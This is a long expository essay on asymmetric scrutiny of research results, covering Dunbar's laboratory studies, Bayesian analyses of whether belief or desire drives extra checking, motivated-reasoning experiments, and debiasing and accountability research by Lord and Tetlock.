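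In *How Scientists Reason*, a master's thesis that Dunbar supervised, Baker (1994) measured how much scientists discussed expected and unexpected results. She analysed four meetings of the immunology laboratory, with each of two postdoctoral researchers presenting at two. She chose one researcher because he had made an important discovery at his second meeting, and the other because no major advance occurred at either of his.

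The presenters reported results from 70 experimental conditions. Of these results, 22 were expected and 27 were unexpected. For the other 21, the presenter had made no prediction or Baker could not establish one. Dunbar later counted only 18 unexpected results from the same meetings. The difference of nine equals the number of results for which Baker could not identify a hypothesis, so Dunbar may have reclassified those.

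| | 22 expected results | 27 unexpected results |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of reasoning by the presenter | 43 | 164 |
| Of these, without prompting from colleagues | 34 | 87 |
| Exchanges started by colleagues | 23 | 176 |
| Passages of reasoning by colleagues | 4 | 91 |
| New hypotheses from anyone | 0 | 41 |

Presenters produced about two passages of reasoning for each expected result and six for each unexpected one. They reasoned more about the unexpected results even when colleagues had not prompted them. The difference in colleagues' own reasoning was not statistically significant, because a few surprises took up most of the discussion. Baker also warns that the counts are not fully independent; for example, one comment could count towards several results.

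Baker's findings seem to conflict with the 88%, but the two studies counted different things. Researchers tried to explain the result away in only 18 of her 255 passages of reasoning about unexpected results, and tried to build a theory from it in 161. Fugelsang and colleagues counted each surprise once, by the type of explanation it received, while Baker counted every passage of discussion. One exciting surprise could therefore produce dozens of theoretical passages, while a suspected bad sample might produce one remark. She also chose a presenter who had made a discovery, which probably increased the amount of theorizing.

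The scientists developed new hypotheses for only some of their unexpected results. They did so for all six that contradicted the presenter's hypothesis and came from a main experimental condition, but for only 8 of the other 21. In further analyses, Dunbar found that scientists ignored an early surprise if it affected only a minor assumption made to get the experiment working. They paid attention to surprises that challenged a central assumption of the field or came late in the project.

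Surprises in control conditions led to new hypotheses less often, in 4 of 11 cases compared with 10 of 16 for the main conditions, though the difference was not significant. A control is a comparison that can show whether the method is working. Baker points out that ignoring a surprising control can backfire, because if the method failed, the main result is unreliable too, even if it is what the scientist predicted.

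### Errors in the expected results

In the 12 meetings that Fugelsang and colleagues studied, 194 results matched the predictions. Nobody knows how many were wrong, because a faulty experiment that gives the predicted answer looks like a successful one. The scientists generally built on these results without questioning them, and the psychologists had no independent way to check them.

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments and its prediction is true in 60 of them. The method fails in 40, equally often whether the prediction is true or false, and a failed experiment gives the predicted result a quarter of the time by accident. These numbers are invented, but they produce about the same share of surprises as the real laboratories had:

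| | Predicted result | Unexpected result |
|---|---|---|
| Method worked | 36 | 24 |
| Method failed | 10 | 30 |

The method failed in 30 of the 54 experiments with unexpected results (56%), but in only 10 of the 46 with predicted results (22%). A scientist is right to suspect the method when a result surprises her, and if she has time to recheck only some of the experiments, she should start with the surprising ones. But if she rechecks nothing else, she will never find the ten failures among the predicted results. In six of those ten the prediction is true anyway, but in the other four a faulty experiment has given her support for a false prediction.

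We can't tell how many errors the laboratory accepted among its 46 predicted results by counting the scientists' discussions of their 54 surprises. Those discussions could have been the same whether the predicted results included two errors or twenty. To find out, someone would have to repeat a random sample of the expected results as carefully as the unexpected ones.

Failed replications are indirect evidence that errors get published. Nuzzo reports that researchers at the biotechnology company Amgen could replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies of cancer and blood disease. But some of those findings may have surprised their authors, and a replication can fail for reasons other than a mistake in the original. Nuzzo also cites the statistician John Ioannidis, who says it is impossible to document how often researchers fool themselves when analyzing data.

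Expected results get some checking, because scientists build controls into an experiment before they know how it will turn out. Fugelsang and colleagues say that scientists include a baseline and a "known standard" because of the risk of technical error. If the known standard gives the wrong reading, the scientist has reason to distrust the whole experiment, including a main result she likes. Controls protect only against the faults they can detect, and only if she takes a failed control seriously when everything else went as expected.

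### Colleagues who challenge an interpretation

In all four laboratories, Dunbar found that colleagues challenged presenters' interpretations of their results. At one talk in the HIV laboratory, a postdoctoral researcher drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings. His colleagues changed seven of them, narrowing three, broadening one, replacing two and rejecting one. In the HIV laboratory, 30% of inferences combined premises from more than one person.

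In experiments, people reasoning alone find it very hard to think of alternative conclusions from the same data. A colleague who knows a different organism or technique may think of one immediately. In Baker's meetings, colleagues proposed 22 of the 41 new hypotheses.

However, colleagues did little to make up for the lack of attention to expected results. They started about one exchange for each expected result, compared with six or seven for each unexpected one. Like reviewers from the same camp, members of a laboratory often have similar expectations, so they tend to leave the same results unquestioned. Dunbar does not report whether the seven conclusions that colleagues changed came from expected or unexpected results.

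### Surprises that scientists welcome

Unexpected results, which a scientist did not predict, are different from unwelcome results, which she did not want. At one immunology meeting, a postdoctoral researcher described an experiment on two kinds of B-cell, a type of immune cell. One kind caused a disease in the heart and the other caused a disease in the joints. (Dunbar changed the names of the diseases to keep the laboratory anonymous.) The researcher had expected each kind to go only to the organ it damaged, but found both kinds in both places.

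The researcher was surprised and excited. The head of the laboratory asked how it could have happened, and the group worked out that one mechanism must let the cells into an organ and another must start the disease. Until then, they had assumed that a single mechanism did both. When they realized what they had found, everyone shouted in excitement. The researcher did not recall that the group had reasoned it out together when he was asked about the discovery a week later, and again up to nine months later.

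A surprise can support the scientist's hypothesis. One of Baker's presenters predicted that a molecule would protect an organism from radiation, and the protection was much stronger than he had expected. Eight of the 18 unexpected results for which Baker could identify a hypothesis were consistent with that hypothesis. An expected result can also be unwelcome. A researcher may test a treatment, expecting it to fail, and still be disappointed when it does. A laboratory that checks only its surprises would not recheck that result, although the researcher who hoped for a cure might want to run the experiment again.

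Scientists' goals may have affected which surprises they pursued. Baker suggests that they are more likely to follow up a finding that could bring them recognition or money. One researcher did not aggressively pursue an unexpected finding with broad theoretical implications because his main goal was to cure a disease. But the coders classified results by what scientists had predicted, not by what they had hoped for. Predictions and hopes often coincide because a confirmed prediction usually helps the project. Surprises could therefore have received extra attention because they were unexpected or because they were unwelcome. Other psychologists have tried to separate the two explanations in experiments.

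## Whether belief or desire drives the extra checking

Most experiments on asymmetric scrutiny, like Dunbar's recordings, do not separate two causes of extra checking. In prior-driven scrutiny, reviewers check a finding more because it conflicts with what they already believe, while in desire-driven scrutiny they do so because they do not want it to be true. A death penalty supporter who criticizes a study that found no deterrent effect could be doing either or both.

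Extra checking based on prior belief can be good practice. If a man's pregnancy test comes back positive, a nurse should repeat it because the result is so unlikely, whatever she hopes it will show.

### Unwelcome findings are usually surprising too

Tappin and colleagues object to outcome switching for this reason. Randomly assigning people to two versions of a study shows what caused a difference in their answers only if the versions differ in just one way that could affect those answers, a condition called excludability. Swapping the result changes both whether readers like the study and whether they find it believable. The same objection applies to experiments in which people read identical information endorsed by their own party or by the other one. If a voter thinks her party usually backs good policies, its endorsement is evidence that a policy is good, and it can sway her even if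 she has no wish to agree with the party.

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) discusses an experiment that Kahan published in 2013. Americans took a short test of whether they stop to think before answering. Kahan told some of them that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it, and told others that climate sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid when told the first, and people on the right when told the second. Both groups may have been defending their side. But someone who already believes her opponents are closed-minded also has a reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which they do better, just as she would doubt a thermometer that gave a low reading in boiling water.

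Belief and desire can produce the same response to evidence, which Druckman and McGrath (2018) call the observational equivalence problem in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. In one study they review, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may not have wanted to believe the message, or they may have had little trust in climate scientists. Even people who move away from a message may be trying to be accurate, since a listener who thinks the speaker's interests conflict with hers can sensibly do the opposite of what he recommends. Druckman and McGrath conclude that little clear evidence exists either way about whether desire drives people's reasoning on climate change.

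### How much belief can explain by itself

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of a hypothesis and thinks that 70% of studies in her field are sound. Sound studies give the right answer 95% of the time, and flawed ones only half the time. She does not care whether the hypothesis is true. A sound study will agree with her if she is right and so is the study, or if both are wrong:

P(agrees | sound) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

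P(agrees | flawed) = 0.5

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(sound | agrees) = (0.7 × 0.86) / (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 80%

P(sound | disagrees) = (0.7 × 0.14) / (0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 40%

She should think the same methods twice as likely to be sound when the result agrees with her beliefs. An experimenter collecting her ratings would record a large agreement effect, even though she has no preference. Koehler used this argument to defend part of his own results.

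The gap depends on how sure she is. If she were 50% sure, she would put the study's chance of being sound at 70% whatever it found. If she were 99% sure, she would put it at about 81% if the study agreed with her and 22% if it didn't. Greater confidence raises her trust in studies that agree with her much less than it lowers her trust in those that don't. A reviewer with strong beliefs and no preferences will therefore look harsh on bad news rather than lenient on good news.

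If her estimates are right, about 60% of the studies that disagree with her are flawed, compared with about 20% of those that agree. She therefore has good reason to check the disagreeing studies first, like a scientist who rechecks her surprising results first.

By the same arithmetic, one disagreeing study should lower her confidence in the hypothesis from 90% to 67%, even though she thinks the study is probably flawed. A second independent one should lower it to 32%, and a third to about 10%. A reviewer can reasonably cite her prior belief as a reason to doubt the first study, but if she is still 90% sure after the third, that belief no longer explains her doubts.

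This example also shows a difficulty with how Druckman and McGrath separate the two causes. On their definition, someone who wants to be accurate may judge a study by how much she trusts its source, but not by her existing belief about the question it addresses. The reviewer above does judge studies by that belief, so they would class her reasoning as directional, even though she wants only the right answer and follows Bayes' theorem. Showing that people trust studies that agree with them is therefore not enough to show that desire is the cause.

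### Messages that contain no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) removed prior belief from the comparison. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that the murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Participants gave their median guess, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a randomly chosen source, either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants judged how likely it was that the message came from True News, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

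Suppose someone guesses 50, and the message is that the answer is greater. True News would send that message if the answer were above 50, and she has just said that the chance of this is one half. Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50, which she also thinks has a chance of one half. If p is the probability she gave to True News before reading the message, then

P(True News | "greater") = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p

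The message should not change her view of the source. The same is true of someone who guesses 80, because each message refers to the person's own guess. However strongly a Republican believes that crime rose under Obama, his guess already reflects that belief.

Participants nevertheless put more trust in messages they liked. Thaler analysed 897 people who preferred one party to the other. On political questions, they rated messages that favoured their party as roughly 62% likely to be true on average, and messages that favoured the other party as roughly 53% likely, a gap of 9.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, including gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination, and it was larger among stronger partisans. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

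Thaler also asked questions about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted welcome political messages 3.7 points more than messages about neutral topics, and unwelcome ones 4.8 points less. Desire seems to have made people more lenient towards welcome messages and harsher towards unwelcome ones, by similar amounts.

The effect made people's errors harder to correct. On political topics, participants trusted messages from Fake News 6 points more than messages from True News. When someone's guess is too favourable to her party, a true message tells her the answer is less favourable than she guessed, and a false one tells her it is more favourable. People tended to believe the more favourable message.

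Some participants may have given answers that favoured their party without believing them. But they would presumably have done that in their first guess too, and would then have had no reason to shift it further. When Thaler let half the participants guess again, they moved more readily towards their party's side. He finds it harder to rule out that people answered hastily at first and reached a more partisan view when they thought again. That could also produce the gap, though he found no sign that they thought longer about messages they liked.

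Participants spent an average of 14.6 seconds on the page with a welcome message and 14.8 seconds on the page with an unwelcome one. Ditto and Lopez's saliva experiment might lead us to expect them to spend longer on bad news, but a one-line message gives a reader nothing to examine. Thaler's result is strong evidence that desire affects what people trust, but not that it makes them check harder. Gesiarz and colleagues' factory game is better evidence that desire affects checking, because it made both answers equally likely and recorded when people stopped looking.

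### Good and bad news about oneself

Other economists have looked for the effect of desire by studying how people respond to news about themselves. In a simple version, a person estimates how likely she is to have scored in the top half on a test, receives a hint that is right three times out of four, and then estimates again. The experimenter knows how reliable the hint is, and so can calculate the correct second estimate from the first. If she starts at 50%, she should move to 75% after a good hint and to 25% after a bad one. If she moves to 70% and 35% instead, she has underreacted to both hints, but more to the bad one.

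Thaler lists three studies in which people changed their beliefs more in response to good news, including those by Eil and Rao (2011) and by Möbius and colleagues, and five that found no evidence of this. He argues that the standard design has trouble detecting desire because people underreact so much to both good and bad hints that a smaller difference between their reactions is hard to see. His own experiment avoids this by sending messages that shouldn't change people's beliefs at all. When he asked participants about their own performance, they trusted messages that they had beaten others more. In later work, he found this pattern only among men, while women were on average unbiased.

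Tappin and colleagues used the same approach for political beliefs. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true, half of them favourable to each party. After each rating, a computer displayed the word "true" or "false", which was correct two-thirds of the time, and participants later rated the statements again. Someone who had given a statement a 60% chance and then saw "false" should have ended up at

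(0.6 × 1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3) ≈ 43%

Tappin and colleagues tested whether analytical thinkers use their skill to protect their party, as Taber and Lodge's work on political knowledge might suggest. They found little sign of this, and the more analytical participants came closer to the correct figures. But the evidence participants saw was a single word on a screen, which gave them nothing to dispute, so the result may not apply to a research paper full of debatable choices.

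Tappin and colleagues also note that the heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's caffeine experiment gave the research low ratings but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk, so the ratings made them look more resistant to the evidence than they were.

Desire may also act at other points. Thaler considers the evidence that people remember pleasant information better to be more consistent than the evidence that they update differently on good and bad news. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, cite an experiment by Exley and Kessler in which people made mistakes in simple addition when the mistakes led to more pleasant beliefs, a pattern that prior beliefs about the world explain poorly.

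### Changing when the desire arrives

The obvious way to test whether desire matters is to create one and measure its effect. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree on this, but argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tried to weaken desire instead. They told some people a fact relevant to a political belief and asked what they now thought, and asked others what they would think if the same fact were true. The hypothetical is less threatening because nobody has to give up a belief over it. Little and Nunnari report that people changed their views less in response to the real fact than to the hypothetical, especially when the fact was unfavourable. But people can doubt a real fact, while they have to take a hypothetical one as given. If they found the unfavourable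 facts harder to believe, prior belief might explain the difference.

Little and Nunnari varied when people acquired a motive. In Bayesian reasoning, the order in which evidence arrives does not affect the final belief. For two independent pieces of evidence,

final odds = starting odds × strength of first piece × strength of second piece

and multiplication gives the same answer in either order. A wish, however, can only influence how someone reads an argument if she has the wish while she is reading. If people reach different conclusions from the same information in a different order, something other than Bayesian reasoning is at work.

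In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot proposals that had support and opposition in both parties. For each proposal, participants saw a reason to vote for or against it, along with politicians from one party who supported it and politicians from the other who opposed it. Some saw the politicians first and others the reason. If people want their party to be right, knowing its position should make them dismiss reasons against that position, so an endorsement should have a larger effect when it comes before the reason.

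Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposal when their own party's politicians endorsed it than when the other party's did. They also rated reasons that fitted their existing opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, the same pattern as in the death-penalty experiments. But the endorsement had no greater effect when it came first. Its estimated effect was 0.8 points smaller in that case, and the data rule out an effect much more than 1 point larger. So this pattern of ratings can appear in an experiment that finds no sign that desire is driving it.

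In the second study, another 1,500 participants each considered three proposals and read four pieces of information about each one. They then wrote an argument for or against each proposal, and earned a bonus if it was more persuasive than someone else's. Little and Nunnari assigned the sides at random, and told some participants their side before they read the information and others afterwards.

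Among people who learned their side after reading, those who argued for a proposal ended up 7.1 points more likely to support it than those who argued against it. Learning the side before reading increased this gap by 4.7 points. The materials mentioned no party and the sides were assigned at random, so neither party loyalty nor prior belief can explain the increase. People who knew their side began moving towards it as they read, which accounted for about half of the increase. But Little and Nunnari had not planned that analysis in advance, and their planned tests of memory found no significant effect. People who knew their side early also had longer to think of arguments for it, which might have persuaded them even if they read everything fairly.

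These results partly fit a theory in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023). Williams accepts that partisans may differ because they see different information or trust different sources, but he argues that loyalty also gives people an unconscious motive to advocate for their party, which turns them into its "press secretaries". The second study supports the idea that advocacy biases people. The first suggests that seeing a party's position is not enough to make someone an advocate, at least on proposals few people had strong feelings about.

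Scientific reviewers are often advocates. A referee who has defended a theory for ten years knows her side before she opens the paper, like the participants who learned their side first. On this evidence, having argued for the theory may bias her more than belonging to a group that favours it.

The order test cannot detect bias in someone whose wishes shaped her beliefs long ago but who now reasons perfectly from those beliefs. She will respond to any sequence of evidence exactly as someone who had reached the same beliefs honestly would. Little and Nunnari think hardly any design could detect this kind of bias. They also consider it less worrying in the long run, because enough information should eventually lead people with different motives to agree. But according to *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, even ideally rational people who share an endless stream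 of evidence may drift further apart.

### Wanting a claim to be true and wanting to believe it

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes a mathematical model of how desire and evidence might combine. It has two unconscious stages. First, the mind works out how probable each hypothesis is, using Bayes' theorem. It then works out how much would be gained by believing each one, and the more rewarding belief becomes the conscious one. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if he exists. The value of a belief is

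V(believe A) = P(A is true) × V(believe A when true) + P(A is false) × V(believe A when false)

Suppose a referee unconsciously estimates that her theory has a 40% chance of being right. Believing it is worth 10 to her if it is right and 4 if it is wrong, because even then she keeps her colleagues' respect for now. Abandoning it is worth nothing if it is right and 5 if it is wrong. On average, believing is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and abandoning is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. Because believing is worth more, she will sincerely believe a theory that the evidence has already made doubtful.

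Now suppose she also wants the theory to be right because it would lead to a cure for a disease. If the theory is right, the cure adds to her happiness whether or not she believes the theory. If the cure is worth 20, both totals rise by 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the difference between them remains 3.4. In Rigoli's model, wanting a claim to be true doesn't affect whether a person believes it, but the benefits and drawbacks of believing it do.

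Rigoli cites reviews that found mixed evidence for optimism, with some studies finding that people consider desirable outcomes more likely, some the reverse, and some neither. He thinks there is better evidence that people's estimates shift when one kind of error would do more harm than the other. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues (2009), people read about a child who picked and ate apples in an orchard where some of the fruit was deadly, then estimated the chance that the child would pick a poisonous one. Their estimates were higher when the father could put up a fence in response to the estimate, so that an underestimate could do harm, than when he could do nothing.

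Another possible explanation for the orchard result is that participants who knew the father was listening gave a high number to get the fence built, without believing it. The factory game does not fit easily with Rigoli's model. Participants' investments paid out regardless of what they believed, so under the model the payments should cancel out, as the cure does, but participants still leaned towards the factory they hoped for. The model could explain this with the added assumption that believing good news is pleasant in itself, but then wanting something to be true and wanting to believe it would usually go together.

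Rigoli's model does explain why desire has limits. It assumes that the value of a reward levels off as the reward grows, so even a huge payment would not persuade people of something plainly false. The model also predicts that rewarding accuracy reduces bias. If the referee placed an extra value of 20 on being right, whichever belief turned out to be right, believing in the theory would be worth 14.4 and abandoning it 15, so she would change her mind without seeing any new evidence.

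### A philosophical defence of uneven scrutiny

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly considers two people who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder. According to a critic's summary in *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), Kelly thinks it can be reasonable to examine contrary evidence more closely than supporting evidence and, as a result, to become more confident after reading mixed evidence. He contrasts this with a form of dogmatism named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. The dogmatist reasons that because her belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so she can ignore it. Someone who practises selective scrutiny at least reads the evidence and looks for flaws in it.

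There is a good argument for trusting what such a person finds. If she discovers that a study had no proper control group, the flaw is real, and anyone who knows about it should trust the study less. She can't be expected to ignore the flaw just because she would have checked a study she agreed with less closely. She also can't examine every study closely, and the calculation above shows that it is sensible to start with the ones that contradict her view.

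But she also knows how she searched. Suppose every study in her field has four debatable weaknesses, and an hour's reading usually reveals three of them while a quick look reveals none. After an hour on the contrary study and five minutes on the supporting one, she will have found three weaknesses in the first and none in the second. Those findings are accurate, but the difference comes from how she spent her time, so it gives her no reason to think the supporting study is better. To become more confident, she would have to treat the supporting study as if she had examined it closely and found no weaknesses.

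A second objection is that the reviewer may count her prior belief twice. In the earlier example, her confidence should fall from 90% to 67% after one contrary result, which already allows for the chance that the study is flawed. Suppose she first uses her belief to lower her estimate of the chance that the study is sound from 70% to 40%, and then uses the 40% when she updates on the result. Her confidence will fall only to 81%, because she has counted her belief in the hypothesis against the study twice, once when rating its quality and again when weighing its result.

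This mistake can make mixed evidence strengthen her opinion. If she reads one study on each side and reasons correctly, they cancel out and she returns to 90%. If she makes the mistake with both, she ends up about 96% sure if the contrary study came first and about 97% sure if it came second. She becomes more confident, and her conclusion depends on the order of the evidence, even though she has no preference about the answer. Little and Nunnari's order test could therefore detect a reasoning error as well as a desire, although this particular error would not explain why people assigned to argue opposite sides move in opposite directions.

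Double-counting can also happen between two people who each reason well. A referee may give a paper a low quality score partly because its result surprises her. The editor, also surprised, may then discount the result once for being surprising and again for the low score. He can avoid this if the referee reports the faults she found in the methods separately from her doubts about the conclusion.

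### What would help each kind of reviewer

An observer can sometimes tell the two causes apart without an experiment. A researcher who hopes for a cure but expects the treatment to fail will recheck a success if belief drives her checking, and a failure if desire does. In Gamp and Renner's study, participants who had expected a high risk of illness were slow to accept a low one, as they would be if belief drove their scrutiny. An editor or manager who has only seen a reviewer attack results that were both surprising and unwelcome cannot tell whether belief or desire drives that reviewer.

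Druckman and McGrath argue that the remedy depends on the cause. People who want to be accurate will respond to evidence they consider credible, which may not be the evidence the communicator finds most convincing. For a reviewer, that evidence might be an independent replication of the surprising study, or figures on how often the method fails. She can also write down in advance how sure she is of the hypothesis and how many contrary results would change her mind. If she writes 90% and accepts the assumptions in the example, she commits herself to doubting the hypothesis after the second contrary result.

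More evidence is less likely to persuade someone who does not want to believe it, because she can give each new study the same extra scrutiny. Druckman and McGrath suggest changing her motivation instead. An organization might reward her for being right, whatever the answer, or give the review to someone with no stake in the answer. It could also let people read the evidence before they learn which side they will have to defend, as Little and Nunnari's second study suggests.

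Mistaking one cause for the other can lead to the wrong remedy. Replacing an expert because she doubts a surprising result may remove the person with the best reasons for doubting it, and a newcomer with no opinion would be easier to mislead. A company may also never persuade a reviewer whose bonus depends on rejecting studies, however many it sends her.

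## Telling reviewers to be fair, and making them answer for their judgement

A manager who suspects a reviewer of bias can ask her to be fair. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the 1979 death-penalty experiment to compare that request with a more specific one.

*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror. They told others to ask at each step whether they "would have made the same high or low evaluations" if the study had come out the other way (the flipped-result question). Stafford reports that participants who tried to be objective were as biased as those in the 1979 study. Participants who used the flipped-result question no longer rated the study supporting their own side as the better one, and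 their views did not become more extreme.

A second experiment looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. To find out whether a stranger is outgoing, for example, a person might ask only about parties and never about quiet evenings at home. Lord and colleagues also tried materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In both experiments, which together tested 150 people, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair.

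A reviewer who is trying to be fair has to judge whether she is succeeding, and on Kunda's account biased people already feel objective. The flipped-result question gives her a specific check. If she has complained that a study compared only ten pairs of states, she can imagine the same ten pairs favouring her side and ask whether ten would still seem too few.

### What the 1984 result leaves open

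Lord later argued that this kind of bias comes from how people think rather than what they want, since an instruction about thinking removed it and an appeal to their motives did not. MacCoun doubts this, because an instruction about thinking might also counteract a bias that desire causes. Ditto and Lopez's saliva experiments suggest that people who like a result may never think to doubt it, in which case a question that raises those doubts could help even though desire caused the bias.

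*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of methods for reducing bias, offers a less flattering explanation. People who have two opposite possibilities in mind may average them, or feel unsure and choose the middle of the scale. In 1979, supporters of the death penalty gave the study on their side an average of 1.5 for quality and the other study −1.6. A supporter who imagined both results and averaged her reactions would give each study about 0, and the gap would disappear without her finding any new faults in either. To rule this out, someone would have to plant errors in the studies and count how many each group caught.

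Equal ratings can also be an overcorrection. As calculated earlier, a reviewer with a well-founded belief has good reason to trust the same methods more when the result agrees with that belief. If she gives both versions the same mark anyway, she disregards what she knows. It is safer to use the flipped-result question to find checks she has skipped than to require equal scores.

A related technique reduces a different bias, anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found that listing arguments against the number weakened the effect, even among experts. This supports the general idea of considering the opposite, but anchoring can occur even when people have no preferred answer.

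In 1984, Lord and colleagues suggested that their method might retrain people's judgement. But participants received the instruction as part of the task, so the experiment could not show whether they would ask the question unprompted a month later. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a review of whether such remedies last, set a stricter test, requiring either a measurement at least two weeks afterwards or better behaviour in real situations unlike the training.

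Some training against other errors has had longer-lasting effects. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes lessons for high-school students on causal illusions, in which people see a cause where there is none. Six months later, the lessons still had an effect on a new task in a different setting. This is encouraging, but it does not show that students would use the lessons to question a conclusion they liked.

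### Training in scientific reasoning

A reviewer who knows more about research methods can find more faults, but she may find them only in studies she dislikes. Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does "putting on your thinking cap" reduce myside bias*, tested whether getting people to think scientifically makes them more even-handed. They recruited American supporters and opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance. Each participant read a news article about a study, which was described as finding either that the law had improved young adults' access to health care or that it had not.

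Some participants solved 11 short problems about scientific evidence as a warm-up, while others solved them afterwards. The three experiments had 605, 870 and 824 participants. The table shows how much higher on a seven-point scale participants rated the study when it agreed with them.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Science problems first | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
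| Number problems first | – | 0.50 | – |
| Science problems first, with an instruction to apply those skills | – | – | 0.39 |

Only the warm-up with the instruction reduced the gap significantly. Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that people need a clear signal to use the skills they have. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the gap was almost the same with the instruction (0.39) as without it (0.49), and nobody received the instruction without the warm-up. The group with no warm-up in the third experiment also happened to show the largest bias of any group, which made an improvement easier to find.

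People who did better on the science problems rated all the evidence more harshly, but they were no less biased, and in the third experiment they were significantly more biased. Taber and Lodge had found the same with political knowledge.

In the last two experiments, Drummond and Fischhoff also asked people to pick the best of three criticisms of the study. The right answer was that the study's two age groups differed in ways other than whether the law affected them. The warm-up raised the share who chose it from 73% to 81% in the second experiment and from 69% to 77% in the third. People did about equally well whether or not they liked the study's result, although their ratings of its quality still differed depending on whether they liked it.

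This fits the earlier suggestion that disliking a result mainly affects whether a reader looks for problems. If so, an editor might do more good by asking every referee the same specific questions than by choosing better-trained referees.

A proper course might do more than a warm-up that took minutes. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave a single training session to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. They found that it improved the students' decisions in a setting that did not remind them of bias. Hane, in *A Classroom Intervention to Reduce Confirmation Bias*, describes an exercise that biology and philosophy teachers designed together. Students who did it used more sources from the other side in their presentations, and gave more reasons against their own conclusions, than students who did not.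 But a student could look up the other side's sources and still examine them more harshly than sources they agree with.

### Answering to somebody else

An organization can also make reviewers justify their judgements. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied this for much of his career, found that its effect on people's thinking depends heavily on who hears the justification.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some participants complete confidentiality and told the others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. They described this person as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Half the participants wrote down their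 private thoughts before stating their opinions, and the other half afterwards.

Coders scored how complex the thoughts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who recognized two sides without connecting them scored 3. The scale for opinions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Opinion, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, opinion first |
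|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 4.80 | 1.64 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 4.68 | 1.39 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 5.49 | 1.32 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 4.37 | 1.47 | 4.67 |

People's thinking was most complex when they did not know their listener's views and had not yet taken a position. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to anticipate any objection. The improvement was modest, since a score of 2.05 is only halfway to recognizing two sides. A complex view can also be wrong, although Tetlock had found in other experiments that accountability made people less overconfident.

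People who knew the listener's views shifted their opinions towards them if they wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions. Those who stated their opinions first did not shift significantly. Some of the shift was probably for show, but private thoughts changed too. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal listener listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts, compared with 0.78 for those expecting no listener. Controlling for the thoughts people listed reduced the shift in opinions but did not eliminate it.

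A reviewer who knows that her boss wants a study approved may hide her doubts, and she may also have fewer of them, because she is preparing for his questions and he will not ask about the weaknesses of a result he wants. If she recommends rejection, she can expect to defend every criticism, so she will check those carefully. Her boss's preference gives her a stake in the answer even if she had none before, and making her more accountable to him gives her more reason to please him.

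This also happens among people doing familiar work. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Before the evidence and before the verdict

Timing also matters. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work, describes an experiment with evidence from a murder trial. People tend to give too much weight to what they hear first. Warning participants that they would have to justify their verdict reduced this tendency only if the warning came before the evidence.

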